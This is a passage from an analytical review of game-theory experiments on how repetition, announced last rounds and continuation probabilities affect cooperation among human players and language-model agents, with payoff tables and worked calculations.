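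Part of the decline may instead occur because players are confused at first and then come to understand the game. In a 2016 study, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West compared how people played a public goods game with other people and with computers. They concluded, according to Embrey and colleagues, that misunderstanding how to earn the most money often explains cooperation better than concern for others does. Such learning could also account for the drop from 38% to 22% among Cooper and colleagues' one-shot players, who had no fixed partner who could disappoint them.

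### People who keep cooperating

If every player learned to defect one round before their partner, cooperation should eventually disappear from a game with a known end, but some people do not try to defect first. Three of Selten and Stoecker's 35 students intended to cooperate through round 10 in all of the last 13 games, and wrote in their notes that they did so on principle.

Andrew Mao and colleagues found in 2017 that such steady cooperators slow the decline in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Selten and Stoecker's learning rule could explain why. A player who defects against a steady cooperator has always defected first, so under the rule that player can only move its next defection later. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects in round 8 earns 28 points if the steady cooperator retaliates, but would have earned 32 by waiting until round 10. Self-interested players who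 meet enough steady cooperators therefore learn to defect later.

Embrey and colleagues found a smaller effect. They estimated how each player learned from experience, then simulated much longer series of games with and without the most cooperative players. Those players slowed the decline only to a limited extent. Even the most cooperative person in the experiment defected at least 34 times, so none of them cooperated unconditionally.

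The payoffs had a larger effect in these simulations. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation was still above 80% after 1,000 games, while in the other three versions overall cooperation soon fell below 10%. When Embrey and colleagues gave the simulated players from the easy eight-round game the hard payoffs, without changing how they learned, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games.

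## Language-model agents near a known last round

People who know when a game will end usually learn to defect shortly before it does. If language-model agents do the same, cooperation could be low in round 10 even without a selfish partner. In several experiments, researchers have told agents which round is the last, but none of these experiments was designed to explain why cooperation would fall below the one-shot rate.

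### Three players and ten announced rounds

In each round of the public goods game in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, three copies of one model each decided whether to put 10 points into the common pool, which the program multiplied by a factor r. The prompt gave the number of rounds and the current round, and instructed each agent to maximise its own payoff. The agents also had a cooperative or selfish personality.

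A contributor gets back a third of its own multiplied contribution, so contributing has a net cost of 10 − 10r/3 points.

| Multiplier r | Net cost to the contributor | Gain to each other player | Gain per player if all contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.33 | 3.67 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 10 |
| 2.9 | 0.33 | 9.67 | 19 |

Because contributing lowers an agent's own payoff in every round, backward induction predicts no contributions at all. The agents' contributions started at roughly 40% to 60% and fell as the game went on. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large all showed this decline, in both English and Vietnamese, and all contributed more when the multiplier was higher. Each curve averages only six to ten runs.

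The timing of the decline does not clearly show that agents were responding to the approaching end of the game. Contributions fell fairly smoothly with English prompts, but with Vietnamese prompts they often dropped steeply in the first three rounds, when at least seven rounds remained. This looks more like the steady decline in human public goods games than a reaction to the last round. Every game had an announced end, so there is no comparison with agents who did not know when the game would end.

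The study checked for an end-game effect by measuring how often the three agents' choices differed. Disagreement fell for all three models, and for Mistral Large it was close to zero by round 10. Contributions had collapsed by then, so the agents' choices matched mostly because they were all keeping their points.

However, agreement rises automatically when contributions become rare. Three agents that each contribute independently with probability 0.5 all make the same choice 25% of the time. At a probability of 0.1, they do so 73% of the time. The growing agreement therefore adds little to what the contribution rates already show.

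Selfish agents contributed at a rate of about 2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 1% for Mistral Large and 0 for GPT-4o, so their contributions could hardly fall at the end. Groups of cooperative agents disagreed for longer, with some still contributing late in the game after others had stopped. By contrast, Buscemi and colleagues found that cooperative GPT-4o pairs cooperated in round 10 of every run. The difference may be due to the third player or to the instruction to maximise personal payoff, which conflicts with a cooperative personality.

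Cooperation did not decline in all of the same models when they played the study's two-player, ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude 3.5 Haiku generally cooperated more as the rounds passed.

### When the first defection comes

The clearest sign of an end-game effect in people is that they first defect earlier as they gain practice. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, looked for this pattern in five small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B are ordinary instruction-following models. The other three write out their reasoning before they answer: Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B Think and a 7B model from DeepSeek.

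Five copies of a model formed a society in which every pair played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt included the number of rounds. The societies then played further series of games, and each agent received an anonymous record of its earlier games, so it could learn how games tend to end but could not recognise a former partner. For each agent and partner, the researchers recorded the round of the first defection, or 11 if there was none, as Selten and Stoecker did with their students.

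The models did not reliably follow the human pattern of cooperating for several rounds and then defecting for good. Some defected at random early on, and others switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. Jung and colleagues concluded that the first defection is a less clear sign of unravelling in these models than in people.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose an agent defects at random in one round out of ten and otherwise cooperates. Its average first defection, with 11 for games without one, comes in round

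1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 6.9.

That is earlier than the average of 7.4 that the Bielefeld students had reached by their last game. Yet this agent has no end-game effect and cooperates in 90% of last rounds.

The experiment also tested whether steady cooperators delay defection by others, and found no consistent effect across these models. In some societies, two of the five agents had instructions to forgive occasional defections and not to exploit the final rounds. This delayed defection by the other three agents by an average of 1.3 rounds when they were copies of Qwen3 and 0.5 rounds when they were copies of the DeepSeek model. Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1 hardly changed, and Gemma 3 defected 2.9 rounds earlier.

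Some reasoning models may show no end-game effect because they already treat earlier rounds like the last one. In round 3 of a 30-round game against a scripted opponent, Qwen3 assumed that its partner would cooperate with probability p, calculated that cooperating would earn 3p and defecting 4p + 1, and defected. This calculation is right for a one-shot game, but it leaves out the next 27 rounds. An agent that reasons this way in every round never cooperates for the sake of later rounds, so it has no such cooperation to withdraw in the last one.

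With a reminder that the best move for one round might not give the highest total, Qwen3 cooperated more and defected later. Llama 3.1 showed no clear change. The prompt template may also have weakened any end-game effect. It gave the total number of rounds but not the current one, so an agent had to count its past moves to know it had reached round 10.

### Strategies that defect in the last round

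The effect is much clearer when models plan a whole game in advance. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. Half of the requests used words such as "selfish" or "opportunistic", and the rest used words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial". Each model wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each of three games.

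The researchers ran every program through a seven-round, four-player game with every possible sequence of opponents' moves. A program receives only the number of its three opponents who cooperated in each round, from 0 to 3, so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible histories before round 7 and 5,461 across all seven rounds. Some programs chose moves at random, so the researchers ran each sequence 30 times.

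This design separates the effect of the last round from the effect of bad experiences with partners. From round 2 onwards, the average history contains the same amount of cooperation before every round. If a program defects more in round 7 than in round 6, the cause must be its rule for the last round, not worse treatment by its opponents.

Willis and colleagues found that selfish strategies from all three models almost always defected in the last round, round 7. Their published averages support this most strongly in the public goods game, where selfish strategies cooperated in 8% of all decisions for Claude, 9% for GPT and 14% for Gemini. Because 75% of the decisions in these averages come from the last round, cooperation in that round could be at most about 11%, 12% and 19%, even if all the cooperation happened then. In the other two games, the upper limits are between 16% and 37%.

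Most cooperative strategies had no rule to defect at the end. The exceptions were Gemini's strategies in the public goods game and in a game where players harvest a common resource that regrows between rounds. In the harvesting game, defecting at the end isn't necessarily selfish, because the group earns the most if everyone holds back until the last round and then takes what remains.

Claude and GPT usually added last-round defection only to the selfish strategies, although every model was asked, with both kinds of request, what it would do "in the first round, last round, etc." That wording could encourage a special rule for the end, but it seems to matter mainly in combination with a selfish instruction. Similarly, in Buscemi's experiments with GPT-4o agents, only pairs containing a selfish agent generally cooperated less at the end.

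The programs fall far short of full backward induction. For each model, the researchers printed the selfish strategy for the public goods game that was closest to that model's average. Claude's strategy defects in the first two rounds and the last, and sometimes cooperates in between. Gemini's strategy defects in the first and last rounds. GPT's strategy also has a special rule for the second-to-last round, when it cooperates only if every opponent cooperated in both preceding rounds. None of the three has a special endgame rule for any earlier round.

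### Changing only the instructions about the future

A program contains its author's plan for the end of a game, but an agent that chooses round by round might act differently. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested such choices by giving agents identical past records and changing only what the prompt said about the future. One version said that the game would end after the current round. The other said that there was a 99% chance of another round, that the agent's move would be visible in later rounds, and that the goal was to earn the most points in the long run.

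The study tested seven families of open-weight models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. It used three models from each family, which were a base model trained only to predict text, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. The record of past rounds was either empty or showed the last 2, 10 or 40 rounds of one of seven invented patterns, such as everyone cooperating or only the partners cooperating. This made 22 conditions, with 20 answers to each prompt.

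The next table shows the percentage of cooperative answers in three of the games. In each, a player always earns more in a single round by not cooperating. In the common-pool game, cooperating means extracting less from a shared resource. In the donation game, it means giving up some of one's own payoff to benefit two other players. The last four columns show changes in percentage points, and the figures after ± are standard deviations across the seven families.

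| Game | Last round | 99% chance of another | Change, all versions | Base | Fine-tuned | Preference- or reward-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool | 43.9 | 59.0 | +15.1 ± 9.7 | +6.2 ± 4.0 | +14.0 ± 10.4 | +25.1 ± 20.6 |
| Public goods | 73.7 | 73.2 | −0.5 ± 4.0 | −0.1 ± 3.4 | +2.5 ± 6.4 | −3.9 ± 6.8 |
| Donation | 61.0 | 64.0 | +3.0 ± 9.9 | −0.8 ± 7.2 | +5.5 ± 12.7 | +4.4 ± 12.2 |

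Only the common-pool game shows a clear average effect. Its increase of 15.1 points is about four times the standard error of 3.7 points (the standard deviation divided by √7). The increase in the donation game and the decrease in the public goods game are each less than one standard error. In the study's three other games with two moves per player, the average change was between 1.5 and 3.0 points.

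Incentives do not explain why the common-pool game stands out. With the study's example payoffs, grim trigger can support cooperation if the probability of another round is at least 0.60 in the common-pool game, 0.33 in the public goods game and 0.50 in the donation game. All three thresholds are far below 0.99, so a self-interested agent could have reason to cooperate in every game if another round was that likely, but in none of them if the current round was the last.

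The story might matter more than the payoffs, because extracting from a shared resource suggests saving some for later, even though in this version taking in one round does not reduce what is available in the next. The researchers did not test that explanation. They also changed three statements at once, so the 15 points cannot be attributed to the 99% figure alone.

The averages are near zero even though the models differ. In the donation game, a standard deviation of 9.9 around an average of 3.0 is possible only if at least one model family donated less when another round was likely. In the public goods game, too, some families must have contributed more and others less when another round was likely.

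In all six two-move games, the changes varied more between model families for both trained versions than for the base models. Training may teach models to pay attention to instructions about the future without teaching them all the same response. The families were also trained on different example answers and, later, with different methods, which could make their responses differ.

Even when the prompt said that the game was about to end, agents contributed in 73.7% of answers in the public goods game and donated in 61.0% in the donation game. This result counts against the idea that the words "last round" are enough to make agents defect. But the averages include base models, which may follow instructions poorly, and none of the agents had a selfish personality.

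### Why the missing future is not enough

Even a strong end-game effect would not explain why cooperation falls below its one-shot rate, because a one-shot game has no future either.

Let f be the cooperation rate in the first round of a repeated game, l the rate in the last round and o the one-shot rate. The fall over the game can be split in two:

f − l = (f − o) + (o − l).

An end-game effect can remove f − o, the cooperation that the prospect of more rounds added at the start. The further drop below one-shot play, o − l, needs another cause.

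In the human experiment by Cooper and colleagues, the cooperation rate was about 64% in the first round, 22% in one-shot games and 23% in the last round. The lack of future rounds could therefore account for the whole fall of about 40 points between the first and last rounds. In Snowdrift, GPT-4o's mixed pairs with English messages cooperated at a rate of 0.51 in one-shot games and 0.22 in the last round. Whatever their first-round rate was, the lack of future rounds cannot explain this difference of 0.29, because one-shot games have no future rounds either.

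Something that differs between round 10 and a single round must be added. One candidate is what the agents have learned about each other.

Liu and colleagues found some evidence that earlier play affects contributions even when no future rounds remain. In public goods prompts that all called the current round final, including real records of earlier play lowered contributions by an average of 15.7 points for the fine-tuned models and 12.0 points for the preference- or reward-trained models. But the standard deviations across model families were 21.9 and 32.0, so both drops were smaller than two standard errors. The prompts with records were also longer, which could have contributed to the drops.

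The other possible explanation is that announcing the last round cues models to defect. Texts about repeated games often recommend defecting in the last round, and a model trained on them might follow this advice when told that it is in round 10 of 10. A one-shot prompt might not trigger the same association, although its only round is also its last. But if Buscemi and colleagues used the same template for both kinds of game, the one-shot prompt may have specified one round in total, which would have partly supplied the same cue.

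Experimenters could test the effect of announcing the last round by adding "this is the last round" to a one-shot prompt with no past record. If cooperation fell, the wording alone would be responsible. They could also show an agent nine past rounds without saying whether the tenth was the last. If cooperation stayed as low as it is in a known last round, the history would be the better explanation.

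### Harmony as a test

Harmony can separate the effects of incentives from those of a cue, because a self-interested player has no reason to defect in its last round. GPT-4o still cooperated less towards the end of this game. Buscemi and colleagues treat the final round as the point where the incentives created by an approaching end are strongest. That makes sense in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Harmony those incentives favour cooperation.

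Defecting in Harmony always lowers a player's own score, but a player who wants to outscore the other would still defect, because it improves their relative score by 1 point whatever the other does. Defecting against a cooperator turns a 5–5 tie into a 3–2 lead, and defecting against a defector turns a 2–3 deficit into a 1–1 tie.

A player that wants to beat its partner might also wait until the last round to defect. If two agents cooperate for nine rounds and one defects in the tenth, the defector wins by 48 points to 47, and its partner has no chance to respond. Cooperating throughout would have given each agent 50. If only the final round's reward counted, as the prompt's unusual rule probably specified, an early lead would not count and the wish to win would matter only in round 10.

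This defence still leaves the problem of equal futures, because an agent that only wants to win should defect in a one-shot game too. But GPT-4o's selfish pairs cooperated at a rate of 0.97 in a single round with English messages.

The best reply is that the agents care about both their own score and their lead over their partners. If an agent values its own points minus w times its partner's, the four outcomes are worth the following to it.

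| Agent's move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 − 5w | 2 − 3w |
| Defect | 3 − 2w | 1 − w |

Defecting is better against a cooperator if w is above 2/3, and against a defector if w is above 1/2. An agent with w between these values prefers to match its partner's choice, so for that agent the Harmony game becomes a Stag Hunt. If w is 0.6, the agent cooperates only when it estimates that its partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate.

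Two such agents could cooperate in a single-round game after exchanging friendly messages, but defect in round 10 of a repeated game because each expects the other to defect. Both expectations would be correct, and defecting would be the better move given each agent's own aims. On this account, the last round does create an incentive to defect, which supports the team's emphasis on the approaching end.

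The reply holds only for a fairly narrow range of w, and no experiment has measured what GPT-4o agents value when their prompt calls them selfish. It also works only if the agents expect defection in round 10 but not in a one-shot game. That expectation has to come from the earlier rounds or the announced ending, so the lack of future rounds is still not enough to explain the difference.

To test whether GPT-4o defects partly to outscore its partner, researchers could swap two payoffs so that a lone defector gets 2 and its partner gets 3. Defecting would then no longer put it ahead. If its cooperation still declined towards round 10, the cause would have to be a learned association with last rounds or something else in the text of the prompt.

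## Experiments in which repetition raised cooperation

In some experiments, repetition raised cooperation, sometimes from almost nothing. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models played four social dilemmas once and then repeatedly. In all four games, the agents came closer to full cooperation when they kept meeting the same partners.

### Six models and four games

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before it answers and one that answers directly. Every model played with every other model and with copies of itself, three times per combination. The agents had no assigned personality, but each was told to maximise its own total points. The moves had neutral labels in the prompt. Each agent gave a probability for each move, and the program used those probabilities to draw a move.

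The Prisoner's Dilemma had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the public goods game, three players could contribute to a pool that the program multiplied by 1.5. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each chose a whole-number price from 2 to 5. If the prices matched, each seller earned that price. Otherwise both earned the lower price, plus 2 for the seller who chose it and minus 2 for the other. Each seller gains by charging 1 less than the other, so two sellers who keep following this reasoning both end up charging 2.

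In the trust game, an investor decided whether to entrust more money to a receiver, and the receiver decided whether to share the returns. Each earned 10 if both cooperated and 4 if neither did. If the investor trusted the receiver but the receiver kept the returns, the receiver earned 20 and the investor earned nothing.

For the repeated games, Tewolde and colleagues told the models in the prompt that there was an 80% chance of another round, and listed the last three rounds. Every game actually ran for 15 rounds. They weighted each round by the chance that a game with a random end would have reached it, so round 2 counted 0.8 times as much as round 1, and round 3 0.64 times as much.

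In theory, players can sustain cooperation in all four games at this continuation probability. The grim-trigger threshold is 0.25 in the Traveler's Dilemma, 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, and 0.625 for the receiver in the trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even three rounds of punishment are enough. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 point, then loses an expected 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95 points, over three rounds of mutual defection.

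### The scores

To combine the games, the team rescaled payoffs so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates fully. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the partner gains 2. If players cooperate at a rate c, the average payoff is 1 − c + 2c, or 1 + c, which rescales to c. The rescaled payoff also equals the cooperation rate in the public goods game.

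In the Traveler's Dilemma, the score depends on the lower of the two prices. In the trust game, the score measures only how often investors trusted, because the two payoffs add up to 20 if the investor trusts and 8 if not, whatever the receiver does.

The table gives each game's score, calculated from the published average payoffs. The last four columns cover reputation (the arrangement most similar to repetition) and two other arrangements explained below.

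| Game | One round | Repetition | Reputation, short record | Reputation, extended record | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

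The five newer models almost always defected in single-round games. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it withheld its contribution about 80% of the time. GPT-4o therefore accounts for most of the 10% cooperation rate in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where the other five models cooperated only about 2% of the time.

With repetition, the overall cooperation rate in that game was 77%. Even if GPT-4o cooperated in every round, the other five models averaged at least 72%. Each combination was run only three times, but the reported uncertainty of the overall rate is only about 3 percentage points, so chance cannot explain a rise this large.

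Tewolde and colleagues also ran Stag Hunt as a check. The average payoff rose from 3.67 points in a single round to 4.79 with repetition, close to the 5 points that the best-scoring groups reached. Repetition seems to have built the trust that Stag Hunt requires in this experiment, although it can also destroy that trust.

Repetition helped less in the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of both games. Early defection lowers scores on this scale considerably because round 1 carries about 21% of the total weight. It also gives conditional cooperators a reason to defect later, and in a group of three, one defector can discourage the other two players from contributing.

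These low scores depend partly on which models were playing. In a simulated population where better-scoring models became more common over 1,000 steps, the average score across the four games rose from 0.59 to 0.99 with repetition and fell from 0.07 to 0.02 in one-shot games. Models that could sustain cooperation with each other earned more in the repeated games and displaced the rest. In the one-shot games, the other models exploited GPT-4o's cooperation, and it disappeared from the population.

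The agents' written reasoning fits the theory of repeated games. A GPT-5.2 judge classified the reasons that agents gave before each move. Agents mentioned their own payoff in most decisions, and in repeated play they also often considered how their move would influence other agents or whether those agents could be trusted. These two considerations were rare under mediation and contracts. The agents described cooperation as a way to earn more later, though their written reasons may not be what produced their moves.

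### New partners, mediators and contracts

In the two reputation conditions, agents changed partners every round but saw what each new partner had done before. The extended record also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. Future rounds were as likely as with a fixed partner, but the average score was only 0.32 with the short record and 0.23 with the extended one.

The agents punished bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round. They did not reward good records, and cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Timing could explain part of this difference, since partners without a record appear only in the first round, when no partner has yet defected against the agent.

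Mediation and contracts make cooperation worthwhile within a single round. A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it. It can cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does, so nobody can exploit a player who delegates.

A contract adds payments between the players. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma must pay 2 points to a partner who cooperates. Two cooperators still earn 2 points each, but a lone defector earns 1 instead of 3, and a lone cooperator earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is then the better move whatever the partner does. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

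Mediation and contracts both scored higher than repetition on average, probably because an agent under a good contract does not have to predict its partner's future behaviour. But they need someone to carry out the mediator's plan or enforce the payments, while repetition only requires the players to meet again.

### Changing the chance of another round

In *CoopEval*'s repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents did not consistently cooperate less when another round was less likely, as they should if they cooperate to protect future gains. The cooperation rates were 0.86, 0.77 and 0.84 at continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. But theory allows cooperation at all three probabilities, because they are above the theoretical threshold of 0.5, so a probability of 0.3 would have been a stronger test. Whether agents saw two, three or four past rounds also made no consistent difference.

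*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tournaments in which the chance of the game ending after each round was 10%, 25% or 75%. Google's Gemini cooperated less when the game was more likely to end, as theory predicts. When the chance of ending rose from 10% to 25%, its probability of cooperating after a partner had exploited it fell from 3.4% to 1.7%, and its probability of returning to cooperation after it had exploited a partner fell from 20.2% to 12.8%. When the chance of ending was 75%, it always defected.

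Unlike Gemini, OpenAI's model cooperated most when later rounds were least likely. It became more forgiving when the chance of ending rose to 25%, and it always cooperated when the chance was 75%. Future gains could therefore explain Gemini's cooperation but not that of OpenAI's model.

Cooperation can also fall when a game is likely to continue for many rounds. *The Memory Curse* reports that cooperation fell as agents saw more past rounds, even though the prompt gave a 99% chance of another round.

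### One game, two models, opposite effects

In 2025, Buscemi and colleagues directly compared one round of an AI-regulation game with ten, and repetition moved the two models they tested in different directions. The payoffs help explain why. In one version, users could see the regulator's reputation and could choose to trust the AI system only if the regulator enforced the rules. When enforcement cost 0.5 points and all three players cooperated, the user earned 4 points and the developer and regulator earned 3.5 each.

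When the user trusted the system, the developer complied and the regulator enforced the rules, none of them could gain by changing strategy alone. A user who withheld trust would earn 0, and so would a regulator that stopped enforcing and lost the user's trust. A developer that broke the rules would pay a fine and earn 2.5. But if the user did not trust the system, complying and enforcing only lowered the developer's and regulator's payoffs, so the outcome in which no one cooperated was also stable. The game therefore resembles Stag Hunt.

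Mistral Large's agents moved from distrust to cooperation in this version, and repeated play may have helped them coordinate on the better outcome. The evidence is not entirely clear, because the paper's discussion section describes users as withholding trust in repeated games of this kind, which contradicts its results for Mistral.

GPT-4o agents already tended to trust and comply in a single round when the regulator's reputation was visible. Over ten rounds their choices became more mixed, and when enforcement cost 5 points, users tended to withhold trust and developers to break the rules. Full cooperation was no longer stable at that cost, because even a regulator that everyone trusted would lose a point in each round by enforcing, unless it caught a developer breaking the rules.

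*Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) describes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between an attacker and a defender. The agents defected more often than not, but penalties fell over the rounds for Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, which suggests that mutual cooperation increased.

### The first round of a trust game

Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, measured how the prospect of more rounds affects cooperation in the first round. A sender with 12 points chose to send 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them, the game tripled that amount, and the receiver could return any share of what it then held. The team compared a single round with the first of six announced rounds. They ran the experiment between November 2023 and January 2024 on the public chatbots ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard, which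 newer models have since replaced.

The table shows the percentage of points that senders gave, first in a one-shot game and then in the first round of six.

| Model | No personality | Selfish | Unselfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | about 50, then about 50 | 23, then 35 | 73, then about 75 |
| Claude | about 50, then over 60 | 20, then 66 | 87, then about 75 |
| Bard | about 50, then about 50 | 49, then 52 | 66, then 56 |

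All three selfish senders gave more at the start of the longer game, while two of the three unselfish senders gave less. One would expect this pattern if where an agent starts limits how far its giving can rise or fall.

But the largest increase disappeared in a version where a die roll could end the game early, although six rounds remained the maximum. The selfish Claude sender then gave only 18%, about as much as in a single round. The die reduced the expected length of the game from six rounds to about four, which hardly seems enough to explain a drop from 66% to 18%.

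In a comparable experiment, human receivers returned 17% in a one-shot game and 34% in the first round of a six-round game. The share returned by ChatGPT-4 without a personality rose from 32% to 51%, but Bard's fell from about 27% to 17%. The chatbots' answers were also not fully independent, since each query had a chatbot play both sides of 30 one-shot games or five longer ones.

### Repeated play with competition between teams

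In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested whether combining repeated play with rivalry between groups raises cooperation more than either does alone. Six copies of a small open-weight model played multi-round Prisoner's Dilemma matches, which either player could end early. In the first condition, each copy played every other copy for a personal score. In the second, two teams of three played only against the other team. The third combined the two, with matches both within and between teams.

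The table shows the rate of cooperation on the first move against an unidentified partner, followed by the rate over all moves.

| Model | Repeated play | Team competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.27, 0.22 | 0.26, 0.23 | 0.39, 0.32 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 0.29, 0.21 | 0.29, 0.13 | 0.43, 0.43 |
| Cogito 14B | 0.61, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.59 | 0.65, 0.55 |

For Qwen3 and Phi-4, the combination produced the most cooperation on both measures, while Cogito cooperated most under team competition alone. Tonini and Galke call the first-move rate "one-shot cooperation", but more rounds could follow in every condition, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of repetition. In eight of the nine cells, the rate over all moves was lower than the first-move rate, which suggests that cooperation usually fell within matches.

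The instructions explain much of the increase in the combined condition. The prompt told agents to seek the highest group score as well as the highest personal score. With the prompt's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two teammates who cooperate add 6 points to their group, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. A player seeking the highest group score should therefore cooperate with a teammate whatever the teammate does. In Qwen3 and Phi-4, the extra cooperation came mainly from matches between teammates. Cooperation on first moves could rise for the same reason, because two of an agent's five possible opponents were teammates.

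### Where the designs differ

The table sets the main comparisons side by side.

| Study | Level in one round | Horizon | Rounds that pay | Personalities | Partner | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buscemi and colleagues, October 2026 | From 0 to 1, depending on pair and game | Ten announced rounds | Only the last, in the Prisoner's Dilemma prompt | Cooperative or selfish | Same | Round 10 |
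| Tewolde and colleagues | 0.07 on average | Uncertain, 80% chance of another round | All | None, told to maximise own points | Same, or new each round | Weighted average |
| Buscemi and colleagues, AI regulation | Varies with model and reputation rule | Ten rounds | Not stated in the main text | None in the main comparison | Same | Average of ten rounds |
| Ou and colleagues | About half of points sent without a personality | Six rounds, or at most six with a die | All | None, selfish or unselfish | Same | Round 1 |
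| Tonini and Galke | No separate one-shot game | Several rounds, with early exit | All | None, but goals differ | Same within a match | First move and average |

The starting level limits how far a result can move in each direction. For example, *CoopEval*'s average score could fall by at most 0.07 but rise by 0.93. However, the starting level does not determine the result. In the October experiment, GPT-4o's cooperative pairs had room only to fall but did not. Of the selfish pairs that started near zero, Claude Haiku 4.5's rose in two games, while Mistral Large's stayed near zero in Snowdrift.

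An agent's assigned personality probably affects more than its starting level of cooperation. An agent told to maximise its total points has a reason to cooperate in a long game, but one told "You are selfish" may treat defection as part of its character even when it earns less. In Pal and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 still cooperated when told to maximise points. The experiments by Buscemi and colleagues and by Ou and colleagues each varied personality, but neither compared the word "selfish" with an instruction to maximise points.

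*CoopEval* and the October experiment also differ in their horizon and payment rule, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma both differences favour cooperation in *CoopEval*. Agents in *CoopEval* could lose future points by defecting in any round, whereas agents in the October experiment had no future points to lose because they knew when the game would end and only the last penalty counted.

This may be the main reason for the disagreement, but the evidence comes from comparing studies that used different models and prompts. Zheng and colleagues varied the horizon within one experiment, but they compared overall cooperation rates, which cannot show whether cooperation in the last round falls below the one-shot rate. None of these studies changed only the payment rule. Adding an 80% continuation probability to the October prompt, and separately making every penalty count, would show how much each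 contributes.

In *CoopEval*, scores were much lower when players had a new partner each round. Changing partners cannot explain why repetition had different effects in *CoopEval* and the October experiment, because players kept the same partners in the repeated games of both.

Training is another difference, and Liu and colleagues could examine it directly because they tested several versions of the same models. In the public goods, common-pool and volunteer games, versions trained on preferences or rewards cooperated more on average in single decisions than versions trained only on example answers, but less than those versions in repeated play. This comparison does not show whether repetition raised or lowered cooperation in either version.

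The experiments also measure cooperation differently. *CoopEval* gives about half of the total weight to the first three rounds and less than 3% to round 10. With these weights, the invented ten-round series used earlier to compare measures averages 0.69, or 0.19 above its one-shot rate, although its final round is 0.20 below that rate.

Some of the increases do not depend on this choice, since Haiku's selfish pairs cooperated more even in round 10. But cooperation could have fallen in the later rounds without much effect on *CoopEval*'s score of 0.77 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Rounds 10 to 15 together carry only about 10% of the weight, so the score would drop by at most 0.10 even if cooperation fell to zero in those rounds.
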